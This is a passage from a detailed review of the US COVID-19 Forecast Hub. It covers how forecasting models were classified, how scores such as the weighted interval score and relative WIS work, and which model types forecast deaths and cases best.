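DDS-NBDS is a seventh statistical model. It is in the hybrid table, but it is described as a Bayesian time-series model for cases and deaths, with no transmission equations. LANL-GrowthRate could be an eighth, although it has a term for the susceptible population. Seven of 36 is 19% and eight is 22%, close to the figure for death models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight models are also on Rahmandad and colleagues' list.

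The "other" category can't stand in for "statistical", because the last two models in it represent transmission and so aren't statistical in the sense used here. Karlen-pypm uses difference equations, which step the epidemic forward one day at a time, with a transmission rate that stays constant for long periods. IBF-TimeSeries combines a transmission model with a fitted curve.

### Hard cases

Almost every compartmental model in the Hub relied on statistics, usually to estimate its parameters. USACE-ERDC_SEIR, from the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center, used Bayesian inference for this, as did UMass-MechBayes. Most other teams in Rahmandad and colleagues' survey used simpler methods, such as choosing the parameters that minimized the squared gap between simulated and reported deaths. It is better to classify a model by what generates its forecast after the data end than by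 whether it was fitted to data, because the second test would make nearly every model in the Hub statistical. SEIR equations generate the forecasts in both USACE-ERDC_SEIR and UMass-MechBayes, so both are compartmental models.

The test is harder to apply to a regression built on transmission equations. In the SIR model, the infectious group grows at a rate of βS/N − γ. Suppose that the transmission rate, β, depends on how much people move around:

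β = a + b × mobility

Growth is then

growth = a × S/N + b × (mobility × S/N) − γ

A forecaster who has estimates of S/N can find a, b and γ by ordinary regression on past growth. The same software can fit an autoregression, but the form of this equation comes from epidemic theory, and the forecast growth slows as susceptible people run out.

FRBSF_Wilson-Econometric, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, was a regression based on SEIR equations. It related growth in each county's infections to mobility, weather and the share of people still susceptible, with a separate intercept for each county. Chharia and colleagues call it a hybrid. It counts as compartmental under Rahmandad and colleagues' rules, statistical if classified only by its estimation method, and semi-mechanistic under the definitions used here.

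Renewal-equation models are similarly hard to classify. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* calls them semi-mechanistic, but a strict split between compartmental models and alternatives groups them with ARIMA.

Even a single study can classify a model inconsistently. USC-SI_kJalpha, from the University of Southern California, estimated the parameters of an SIR-type model with fast linear regressions and used a random forest to produce its quantiles. Chharia and colleagues list it in their table of ensembles and give its method as SIR. It was the best model of the third wave, and in their discussion they describe that model as machine learning and call a variant of it a hybrid.

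The best-known model to change category came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Adiga and colleagues report that its early versions fitted an S-shaped curve, the Gaussian error function, to each state's cumulative deaths. The curve had three parameters: the peak death rate, the date of the peak and the speed of growth. IHME took many of the values from the outbreak in China. Daily deaths under this curve follow a bell shape, falling as fast as they rose. Nothing in the equation represents infection, so these versions were clearly statistical.

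IHME then replaced it with a model built around SEIR equations. According to Rahmandad and colleagues' appendix, the new version estimated past infections from reported deaths and used them in the SEIR equations. It also estimated how state policies affected mobility and how mobility affected transmission. If projected deaths in a place passed 8 per million people a day, the model lowered transmission there, on the assumption that distancing measures would return. Rahmandad and colleagues classify the model as mechanistic. "Hybrid" would also be reasonable, because much of the model consists of estimated relationships between policy, mobility and transmission.

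The Hub's website still listed IHME's model as IHME-CurveFit when IHME submitted its last forecast in December 2022, although the method had changed by then. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) lists the model as IHME-SEIR. It would therefore count as statistical under its name on the Hub's website, but as compartmental under its latest method. Only a week-by-week count would show the switch.

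Teams' own ensembles are the last difficulty, because the label "ensemble" doesn't identify the types of model combined. LNQ-ens1 combined two boosted-tree models with a neural network, so it was entirely machine learning. UVA-Ensemble combined an autoregression, a neural network and an SEIR model. Caltech-CS156 averaged 14 models, including autoregressions, decision trees, several neural networks and two epidemiological models.

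### The European Hub and the published literature

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* avoids some of these problems by sorting 47 models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, active between March 2021 and March 2023, into agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other. Renewal models and regressions built on transmission equations can go into the semi-mechanistic class, so "statistical" doesn't have to include every model that isn't compartmental. But machine learning has no class of its own, so the scheme can't separate a neural network from an autoregression unless one of them is classed as "other".

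Other researchers count machine learning as statistical. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* divides short-term forecasting methods into mechanistic, statistical and hybrid, and gives time-series models, decision trees and deep learning as examples of statistical methods. Under this broader definition, the statistical share of the models that Rahmandad and colleagues classified rises from about 22% to 38%.

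Comparisons between the Hub and published research should also use the broader definition. Nixon, Jindal and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Prospective COVID-19 Modeling*, reviewed 136 papers and preprints that made predictions for the United States, its states or its counties. They searched in August 2021, kept only papers from journals in the top 10% of their field by citation score, and then added 17 preprints by Hub teams. Of the papers reviewed, 47% used a compartmental model, 43% a statistical model, 12% a hybrid and 9% an agent-based model.

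The percentages add up to 111% because some papers fell into more than one category. About 64 papers used compartmental models and 58 used statistical ones, a small gap. Nixon and colleagues include machine learning under statistical models, and they count a model as a hybrid only if it has separate compartmental and statistical layers, not if it just uses statistics to fit a compartmental model. A looser definition of a hybrid would have moved papers out of the compartmental group and might have left statistical models as the largest group.

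Here is how the main counts compare:

| Source | What it covers | Compartmental | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Taylor | 49 teams, April 2020 to January 2021 | About half | Agent-based, statistical, deep learning and others |
| Rahmandad and colleagues | Hub models up to March 2021 | About half | 38% non-mechanistic (16% machine learning), 12% ensembles, under 4% agent-based |
| Chharia and colleagues, without duplicates and Hub models | 36 case models, July 2020 to January 2022 | 11 | 4 machine learning, 7 ensembles, 5 hybrids, 9 other |
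| Nixon and colleagues | 136 US papers up to August 2021 | 47% | 43% statistical (with machine learning), 12% hybrid, 9% agent-based |

On the broader definition, 38% of the Hub's models were statistical, similar to the share in published papers (43%). If the Hub's share seems low, the share in COVID-19 modelling generally should seem low too. The comparison is rough, though, because most of the papers (60%) made predictions more than four weeks ahead, often under several scenarios, and compartmental models are a natural choice for such predictions. Nixon and colleagues also found that most of the models that informed decisions in real time had not yet appeared in journals.

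### How far relabelling could change the answer

By Rahmandad and colleagues' figures, 22% of models were statistical in the narrow sense. Regressions built on transmission equations are harder to classify. They are somewhere among the 9% of models that used a method called "state resetting", which means bringing the simulated numbers of susceptible and infectious people into line with the data before forecasting. Counting that whole group as statistical would raise the share to 31%. Adding every ensemble, including those with SEIR models inside, would raise it to 43%. That count is far more generous than the descriptions justify, and several more disputed models would still have to be counted as statistical to reach half.

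The result is less secure under the broader definition, which counts all models without transmission equations. Their share is 38% under Rahmandad and colleagues' coding, but the same two steps, which treat ensembles and regressions differently, would raise it to 59%.

In the Hub's first year, about half of the models were compartmental, a little under two-fifths had no transmission equations, and about a fifth were statistical models that didn't use machine learning. These counts support the narrow form of the claim for that year. After March 2021 the mix shifted away from compartmental models, but the counts don't show how much the statistical share rose.

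## How the Hub scored models against one another

A fair comparison of the Hub's models needs a measure that applies to any quantile forecast, regardless of method, and accounts for the uncertainty each team reported. Suppose two teams both forecast a median of 100 deaths for a week in which 120 people die. If one team's range includes 120 and the other team's forecast gives it almost no probability, the first forecast is more useful to a hospital, even though the medians are equally wrong.

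### The weighted interval score

The Hub's main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It builds on a score for a single prediction interval. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, y the outcome, and α the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome outside the interval. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, and for a 95% interval it is 0.05. The interval score is

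ISα = width + (2/α) × miss

The width is u − l. The miss is l − y if the outcome falls below the interval, y − u if it falls above, and zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. Because the width always counts, vague forecasts cost something even when they turn out right. Each death beyond the edge of a 50% interval adds 4 points, and each death beyond the edge of a 95% interval adds 40.

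The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = (w0 × |y − m| + w1 × ISα1 + … + wK × ISαK) / (K + 1/2)

The usual weights are w0 = 1/2 for the median and wk = αk/2 for each interval. In the Hub, the number of intervals, K, is 11 for deaths and hospitalizations and 3 for cases.

Here is the calculation with two intervals for a week with 120 deaths:

| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
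|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 90 to 110 | 97 to 103 |
| 95% interval | 70 to 140 | 90 to 110 |
| Median's error × 1/2 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| 50% interval score × 0.25 | (20 + 4 × 10) × 0.25 = 15 | (6 + 4 × 17) × 0.25 = 18.5 |
| 95% interval score × 0.025 | 70 × 0.025 = 1.75 | (20 + 40 × 10) × 0.025 = 10.5 |
| Sum | 26.75 | 39 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 10.7 | 15.6 |

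The narrow forecast scores worse mainly because its 95% interval stops at 110. If 100 people had died, it would have scored much better, with a WIS of 0.8 against 2.7. It scores better only when the outcome is within about eight deaths of 100.

A forecaster who put every quantile at 100 would have a WIS of 20, the same as the absolute error. Bracher and colleagues therefore describe the WIS as a generalization of the absolute error to probabilistic forecasts, in the same units as the data. The score is the sum of penalties for interval width, overprediction and underprediction. In the example, width accounts for 2.7 of the wide forecast's 10.7 points and 0.8 of the narrow forecast's 15.6, and underprediction accounts for the rest of both scores.

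### Why honest uncertainty gives the best score

The WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Multiplying an interval score by its weight, α/2, gives α/2 times the interval's width plus the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. For a 95% interval, raising the upper end by one death therefore adds 0.025 to the weighted score whatever the outcome, but subtracts one point if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 2.5% chance of an outcome above the upper end, so the best upper end is the forecaster's own 0.975 quantile. The same reasoning applies to the other quantiles, so a team can't expect to gain by reporting intervals narrower or wider than it believes.

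Until its 2018/19 season, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, used a score that gave credit for probability placed anywhere within a set distance of the outcome. Bracher and colleagues note that this score was easy to interpret but improper.

A common proper alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the observed value. The Hub could not calculate it from quantiles, which do not specify the probabilities beyond the outermost interval. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% interval, and such outcomes can dominate an average logarithmic score.

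The two scores can also disagree about which of two bad forecasts is better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the beds a hospital will need, when it turns out to need 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a 95% quantile of 118, and the second has a mean of 80 and a 95% quantile of 128. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score because its wider spread gives 190 a higher (though still tiny) probability. The second has the better, lower WIS (88.9 against 105.3, according to their 2022 *Correction*) because its quantiles were closer to 190. For planning beds, the WIS ranking makes more sense. An official for whom one badly misguided forecast would be disastrous might prefer the harsher logarithmic score.

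### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals at a given level. A well-calibrated model's 95% intervals contain about 95% of outcomes. Lower coverage means the model was overconfident, and higher coverage means its intervals were wider than necessary.

Coverage is easy to explain to officials, but it isn't a proper score. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session from a training course on infectious disease forecasting, explains that a team could achieve perfect 90% coverage by making nine of every ten intervals infinitely wide and the tenth infinitely narrow. In the Hub's 2024–25 forecasts of hospital admissions, CMU-climate_baseline, which forecast from admissions at the same time of year in earlier years, had close to ideal coverage. Its 50% intervals covered 49% of outcomes and its 90% intervals covered 93%. But the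 intervals were so wide, and the medians so far off, that its average WIS was 130, against 41 for the Hub's ensemble.

A model can also have good average coverage even if its intervals are too wide in quiet months and too narrow during surges, because the two errors can cancel out.

### Why raw averages mislead

Averaging the WIS of all their forecasts is a fair way to rank models over a season only if every team forecasts the same places in the same weeks. Teams in the Hub joined late, dropped out, skipped weeks and left out states, and WIS depends heavily on the size of the numbers being forecast. An error of 10% is 10 admissions in a state that reports 100 and 1,000 in a country that reports 10,000. Weeks differ in the same way. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* notes that scores tend to be lower when incidence is low, which makes any forecaster who took part mostly in those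 periods look better than they are.

In NFIDD's table for 2024–25, CFA_Pyrenew-PyrenewHEW_COVID had the lowest average WIS, 7.6, but it had submitted in only 11 of 33 weeks, for two of the four horizons. Metaculus-cp had by far the highest, 1,315, because it forecast only the national total. When NFIDD compared models on the forecasts they had in common, the CFA model scored worse than the ensemble and Metaculus-cp was about average. Google_SAI-Ensemble, which submitted in 12 weeks, had a raw average of 26, less than half the baseline's 60, but it did slightly worse than the baseline on shared forecasts.

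Evaluators often leave national forecasts out of their averages to keep one large number from dominating fifty smaller ones. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* does this for most of its summary measures. Excluding national forecasts doesn't solve the problem of missing weeks.

### Relative WIS, step by step

Relative WIS deals with missing forecasts by comparing models in pairs. Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) write out the steps in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, which follows the method used for the US Hub:

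1. For each pair of models, take only the forecasts that both made and divide one model's mean WIS by the other's.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. It treats a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 as equal and opposite.)
3. Divide each model's result by the baseline's, so that the baseline scores exactly 1.

Suppose that the baseline and two models have these scores in one quiet week and one surge:

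| | Quiet week | Surge week | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Model B | No forecast | 40 | 40 |

By raw averages, model B is the worst of the three, even though it beat the baseline in the only week it forecast. The pairwise ratios correct this. Model A and the baseline share both weeks, so their ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Every ratio that involves model B uses the surge week alone:

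| | Ratio to baseline | Ratio to A | Ratio to B | Geometric mean | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

A relative WIS of 0.83 means roughly 17% less error than the baseline, after some allowance for which weeks model B forecast. A direct comparison with the baseline would give 0.80. The extra 0.03 comes from the comparison with model A, which did even better in the surge week, and this suggests that the baseline was easy to beat then. If model B had kept the same ratio to model A in both weeks, it would have scored 0.89, so the adjustment is only partial.

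Published versions of this method differ. Meakin and colleagues leave the baseline out of the geometric mean in the second step. NFIDD skips the third step, so a score of 1 represents the average model instead of the baseline, and each score depends on which other models are included. When NFIDD dropped eight models with few forecasts, the ensemble's score improved from 0.74 to 0.70, although its forecasts had not changed. Dividing by the baseline's score reduces that change to 0.73 to 0.72.

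The method also needs enough overlap between models. NFIDD's rule of thumb is that any two models should share at least half of their targets, and Google_SAI-Ensemble, with only 12 weeks of forecasts, could not meet it. Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of the Hub's death forecasts included only models with eligible forecasts in at least 60% of the 79 weeks. No calculation can recover forecasts that a team chose not to send. According to NFIDD, some teams hold back a forecast when they are unhappy with it or when their algorithm fails to converge, which may happen in the hardest weeks. Their scores then reflect both the model and the team's judgement about when to use it.

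Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models on every individual forecast and rescaled the ranks so that the best model got 1 and the worst got 0. Sixth place out of 21, for example, becomes 0.75. These standardized ranks show how consistent a model is and give large and small states equal weight, but a model that did slightly worse than its competitors can get the same rank as one that did far worse.

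### Scoring on the log scale

Relative WIS makes the comparison fairer, but large counts still dominate the averages inside each ratio. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence on size in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For the ensemble's case forecasts two weeks ahead, a median forecast ten times as large was associated with a WIS about 7.5 times as high.

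To address this, Bosse and colleagues take the logarithm of the outcome and of every quantile before calculating the WIS. A forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur and a forecast of 2 when 4 occur are both too low by half. On the natural scale the errors are 200 and 2, but on the log scale both are 0.69, the logarithm of 2. In practice, they first add 1 to every number because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 shrinks the log-scale errors for very small counts.

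Log-scale errors also measure how well a model forecast the growth rate. Suppose a state's weekly cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 in four weeks. One team forecasts no growth and is 1,000 too low, while another forecasts 4,000 and is 2,000 too high. Both teams' forecasts of average weekly growth were off by 0.17 on the log scale, so that scale penalizes them equally, whereas the natural scale penalizes the second team twice as much.

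Changing the scale can reverse a ranking even when nobody changes a forecast. Consider two models that forecast one week at the peak of a wave and one at the start of the next:

| | Forecast at the peak (outcome 10,000) | Forecast at the upswing (outcome 400) | Average error | Average log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 12,000 | 360 | 1,020 | 0.14 |
| Model D | 11,000 | 200 | 600 | 0.39 |

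Model D scores best on the natural scale because its forecasts were closer at the peak, where the numbers were large, while Model C scores best on the log scale because it predicted the new wave.

Bosse and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts from seven European Hub models between March 2021 and December 2022. The two scales usually ranked the models similarly for a single forecast, but the rankings differed noticeably once scores were averaged over many weeks and places. ILM-EKF's case forecasts moved up on the log scale because they often overshot, which that scale penalizes less. The baseline moved down because its intervals often reached close to zero, which makes them very wide in relative terms. The ensemble came first on both scales. In NFIDD's comparison of 11 models for 2024–25, switching to the log scale moved CMU-TimeSeries from eighth place to third.

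Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale, arguing that an error of 200 deaths should count for more than an error of 2. That is the right priority for allocating ventilators, but the log scale is more informative about whether a model can anticipate a wave, provided that tiny counts don't dominate the score. Models that carry recent growth forward, as many compartmental models do, overshoot at peaks, and the natural scale penalizes this more heavily than the log scale does.

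Whichever scale evaluators use, they have to transform the forecasts before scoring them, because taking the logarithm of the scores afterwards makes the measure improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, doing so favoured overconfident forecasts.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

A relative WIS of 0.9 could reflect real skill or a few lucky weeks. Economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test to tell the two apart. For each week, the tester subtracts one forecaster's loss (usually the absolute or squared error) from the other's. If the two are equally accurate in the long run, these differences should average zero. The test statistic is

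DM = average difference / standard error of that average

and a value far from zero is evidence of a real difference. The difficulty is in the standard error. A team that misses a turning point is often wrong for several weeks in a row, so twenty weekly errors hold less information than twenty independent ones would, and a calculation that ignores this will find significance too easily.

In *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023) applied a version of the test designed for short, correlated series. They took the eight teams that had forecast cumulative US deaths every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021 and tested their central forecasts, not the intervals. For a benchmark with no epidemiology in it, they fitted a quadratic, a + b × t + c × t², to the last five weekly totals and extended it, never letting the total fall. Because errors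 became much larger from November 2020, they tested the two 20-week halves separately. With so few weeks, a statistic had to be beyond ±2.57, instead of the usual ±1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

The average absolute errors, in deaths, for some of the forecasts were:

| | June–October 2020, 1 week ahead | June–October 2020, 4 weeks | November 2020–March 2021, 1 week | November 2020–March 2021, 4 weeks |
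|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic benchmark | 654 | 6,541 | 2,415 | 15,132 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 1,063 | 2,559 | 5,681 | 8,640 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 1,144 | 2,512 | 5,009 | 11,601 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 1,583 | 7,048 | 4,260 | 12,443 |
| Hub ensemble | 945 | 1,899 | 4,943 | 9,422 |

One week ahead, no team beat the benchmark in either half. Four of the eight were significantly worse in the first half and six in the second. At three and four weeks, the order changed. In the first half UMass-MechBayes, GT-DeepCOVID and the Hub's ensemble were all significantly better than the benchmark. In the second half no advantage reached the 5% level. (These results come from one of two versions of the test in the paper, and the other gives a similar picture.)

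A large advantage can fail the test if its standard error is also large, as happened with UMass-MechBayes's forecasts four weeks ahead. In the first half, the model's average error was 3,982 deaths lower than the benchmark's and the statistic was 2.95, which implies a standard error of about 1,350. In the second half, the gap widened to 6,492 deaths, but the standard error roughly doubled to 2,650 and the statistic fell to 2.45. The lack of a significant second-half result is therefore weak evidence that the model had stopped being useful.

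The results also show no clear split by kind of model. The two individual teams that beat the benchmark in 2020 used a compartmental model and a neural network. The benchmark that won at one week was purely statistical. LANL-GrowthRate, the closest to a statistical model among the eight, did slightly worse than the benchmark over four weeks in the first half and better in the second.

The one-week result may exaggerate the teams' weakness. Coroneo and colleagues fitted their benchmark to death totals from CDC's website and scored all forecasts against the same series, whereas the Hub's targets came from Johns Hopkins. Any constant gap between the two cumulative counts would appear as an error in every team's forecasts but not in the benchmark's. The errors are consistent with this, since all eight teams' one-week-ahead forecasts were too low on average over the whole period, by about 2,500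 to 5,100 deaths, while the benchmark's average error was close to zero.

The results also depended on the loss function. When Coroneo and colleagues penalized underprediction more heavily than overprediction, almost all the significant results for forecasts more than one week ahead disappeared. But the teams had been told to expect scoring by absolute error, and might have made higher forecasts under a different rule.

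The Diebold-Mariano test is harder to extend to the whole Hub because forecast errors tend to be correlated between states such as Ohio and Indiana, and between horizons such as two and three weeks ahead. Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension for such data. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) left out formal tests for a similar reason when they evaluated the European Hub in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. Small differences in published relative WIS tables therefore deserve caution.

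### Live forecasts and models tested later

The quadratic benchmark had another advantage over the teams, since Coroneo and colleagues built it after the period was over. Many papers similarly run a new model on past data, score it against forecasts in the Hub's archive and report that it would have ranked near the top. This comparison favors the new model even if the researchers withhold data from the weeks it is forecasting.

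One reason is that the data have changed. Suppose a state reports 300 deaths in a week, but 100 of them happened a month earlier. A live team that expects no change forecasts 300 for the following week, when there are 200 deaths, so its forecast is off by 100. The state later moves the 100 misplaced deaths to the correct dates. A researcher who applies the same rule to the corrected data a year later starts from 200, forecasts 200 and is exactly right. Live teams faced this problem on a much larger scale with Ohio's backlog of February 2021. Sherratt and colleagues reduced the problem in their evaluation by leaving out forecasts made around any week that later releases revised by more than 5%. A better remedy for a retrospective test is to give the model, for each forecast date, only the data as reported by that date.

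Every other input needs the same care. In Meakin and colleagues' study of English hospitals, models that predicted admissions from local cases became more accurate, especially at longer horizons, when the researchers supplied the cases that actually occurred instead of forecasts of them. They did this openly, to measure the value of perfect case forecasts. A retrospective test can include later information by accident if a mobility or testing series contains values published after the forecast date. The weights in a combined forecast can also leak information. NFIDD built a weighted ensemble from scores up to the previous week, but calculated them with end-of-season data, and describes this as "kind of 'cheating'".

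The effect of hindsight on a model's design is harder to undo. A modeller working in 2022 knows that the winter wave of 2020 peaked in January, that vaccines arrived and that Delta spread faster than earlier variants. This knowledge can guide the choice of inputs, the length of the fitting window or how quickly growth should fade, even if the code uses no future data. Trying many versions adds to the advantage. If 20 versions of a model are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their measured relative WIS varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, the best of the 20 will score about 0.91 on average. A paper that reports only that version will show a 9% improvement that is due entirely to chance.

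Live teams also had practical problems that a retrospective test leaves out. They worked to a weekly deadline, fell ill, found bugs and, in one week of January 2025, had no new target data because none were released. But they could also correct odd-looking data by hand or decline to submit, which an automatic retrospective run usually can't do.

Sherratt and colleagues argue that time-stamped forecasts allow a true test on unseen data and prevent retrospective claims of performance. A live record is much stronger evidence of how a model performed during the pandemic than a later reconstruction. Retrospective tests are better at isolating the effect of a method, because one researcher can give several models identical data and change a single feature. They are most convincing when the researcher uses the original versions of the data, settles the model's design using data from an earlier period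 and runs the competing models under the same conditions, instead of comparing a new model's reconstructed forecasts with other teams' live ones.

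## Which kinds of model did best in the United States

No kind of model was best throughout the Hub's live forecasting. The most accurate individual model for deaths was compartmental, while a machine-learning model was the most accurate for cases during most of the first year. Almost every kind included models that did worse than the naive baseline, and accuracy often varied more within a kind than between kinds.

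### Death forecasts

Cramer and colleagues scored weekly death forecasts from 28 models, including the Hub's own ensemble and baseline, over the 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble came first with a relative WIS of 0.61, or about 39% less error than the baseline after allowing for which forecasts each model made. In all, 18 models beat the baseline, 17 of them from individual teams. Seven of those 17 scored 0.75 or less:

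| Model | Kind | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Mechanistic (difference equations for transmission) | 0.64 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | Compartmental | 0.72 | 82% |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | Statistical (projects deaths from reported cases) | 0.74 | 80% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Machine learning (neural network) | 0.75 | 84% |
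| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | Machine learning (county data, including mobility) | 0.75 | 80% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | Semi-mechanistic (SIR-type equations fitted by regression) | 0.75 | 52% |

The top three models all represent transmission, but some mechanistic models ranked near the bottom. PSI-DRAFT and UCLA-SuEIR, both built on SEIR equations, scored 1.51 and 1.37 respectively.

Of the 26 teams' models, 14 were mechanistic, and ten of those beat the baseline. Three of the seven statistical models (counting LANL-GrowthRate) also beat it, as did both machine-learning models and both models that combined transmission equations with regression or a neural network. The remaining model, one team's own ensemble, did not. Mechanistic models did better than statistical ones as a group, but the numbers are small. If the kind of model made no difference, three or fewer of the seven statistical models would beat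 the baseline by chance about 21% of the time. One of those seven, CEID-Walk, which Cramer and colleagues call naive, tied with the baseline.

Overconfidence caused many of the mechanistic models' poor scores. The central forecasts of Covid19Sim-Simulator, an SEIR model, were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes, and its relative WIS was 1.02. The 95% intervals of UCLA-SuEIR and PSI-DRAFT contained 31% and 34% of outcomes. The width of a forecast's intervals depends on which quantities the modeller treats as uncertain, not on the SEIR equations, and a team can make the same mistake with a regression. RobertWalraven-ESG, a statistical model, also had slightly more accurate central forecasts than the baseline but a worse relative WIS (1.13), and its 95% intervals contained 51% of outcomes.

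Relative WIS is sensitive to very bad forecasts, so a few of them could also ruin a model's average. epiforecasts-ensemble1 was usually competitive, but occasional very bad forecasts gave it the worst relative WIS in the study, 3.17. When Cramer and colleagues ordered the models by how seldom they ranked near the bottom on individual forecasts, it came eighth of 28.

### How the rankings moved

Only the Hub's ensemble ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model. It was also the only model that beat the baseline in all 55 places Cramer and colleagues examined. Its relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana and 0.5 for the nation, but 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, where weekly deaths were usually few and the baseline was hard to beat.

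Cramer and colleagues divided the period into four phases: spring 2020, summer 2020, winter 2020–21, and the Delta wave. Only UMass-MechBayes and the ensemble ranked in the top three in three of the four phases. They also beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three phases, as did Karlen-pypm and GT-DeepCOVID. The most consistent individual models were therefore two mechanistic models (UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm) and a neural network (GT-DeepCOVID).

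Positions further down the list were less stable. In a ranking of 23 models that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) presented in February 2021, the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes already held the first two places, but the baseline was ninth. In the final ranking by the same measure, the baseline was 16th of 28. Whether most models beat the baseline therefore depended on when the ranking was made and which models were taking part. Because the two lists include different models, the change doesn't show that individual teams improved.

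Even the ensemble did poorly in some weeks. Its four-week forecasts were at their worst in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better. Its one-week forecasts were at their worst in mid-January 2021, when nine did. In several steep waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota in late 2020 and Florida during the Delta wave, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide.

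Cramer and colleagues warn against ranking models only on periods of dramatic change, even though these periods matter most to hospitals. Such a ranking would reward a model that always predicts dramatic changes, because it would count the weeks when a change happened and leave out the model's false alarms.

More models also beat the baseline at four weeks than at one. One week ahead, the baseline's average WIS was 35.8 and 11 models did better, the best with 24.9. Four weeks ahead, the baseline's average was 70.1 and 19 models did better, the best with 39.9. The largest improvement on the baseline rose from 30% to 43%, even though every model's errors grew. Deaths seldom change much in a week, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Over four weeks, estimating growth well improves a forecast more.

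These scores are good evidence about individual models but weaker evidence about kinds of model. As Cramer and colleagues point out, the Hub did not collect versions of the same model with one feature switched on or off, so differences in how teams built and checked their models would confound any comparison. For example, UMass-MechBayes had SEIR equations, a flexible transmission rate, well-calibrated intervals and a team that corrected the data by hand every week, and we can't tell from its score how much each contributed. Data sources varied too. Four of the seven best individual models used information beyond reported cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as mobility.

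### Case forecasts and turning points

Cases proved much harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored forecasts one to four weeks ahead made between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the nation. (The paper's abstract states that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which doesn't match the state results.)

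Six models beat the baseline at both levels. One was the Hub's ensemble, and the other five each used a different approach: a machine-learning ensemble (LNQ-ens1), a semi-mechanistic model (USC-SI_kJalpha), a statistical model (LANL-GrowthRate), a neural network combined with an SEIR model (Microsoft-DeepSTIA) and a compartmental model (CU-select, the Columbia University team's preferred version).

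LNQ-ens1 had the best record by most measures. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the nation, the states and the counties. Some other models' intervals contained as few as 23%. But the LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so the model was never tested on them. The team chose the weights of its three component models by hand each week, based on the previous week's results. Lopez and colleagues therefore could not tell whether its success came from a particular component, the data, the hand weighting or something else.

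To study turning points, Lopez and colleagues used estimates of Rt to label each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or trough. They then regressed the logarithm of each model's WIS on the phase, adjusting for the horizon and the number of cases, and compared the results with the baseline's average over all phases. Most models did better than this average at peaks and in troughs, but worse while cases were rising or falling. Only LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's ensemble did better in all four phases.

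The direction of the forecasts helps explain the pattern. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as "increasing" if its whole 50% interval was above the latest count, which meant the forecasting team saw at least a 75% chance of a rise. Such forecasts were most common at peaks, when the rise was about to end. Many teams likewise forecast declines for troughs, when cases had already stopped falling. Models that carry recent growth forward would produce this delay. The most common forecast was "stable or uncertain", even when cases were changing quickly.

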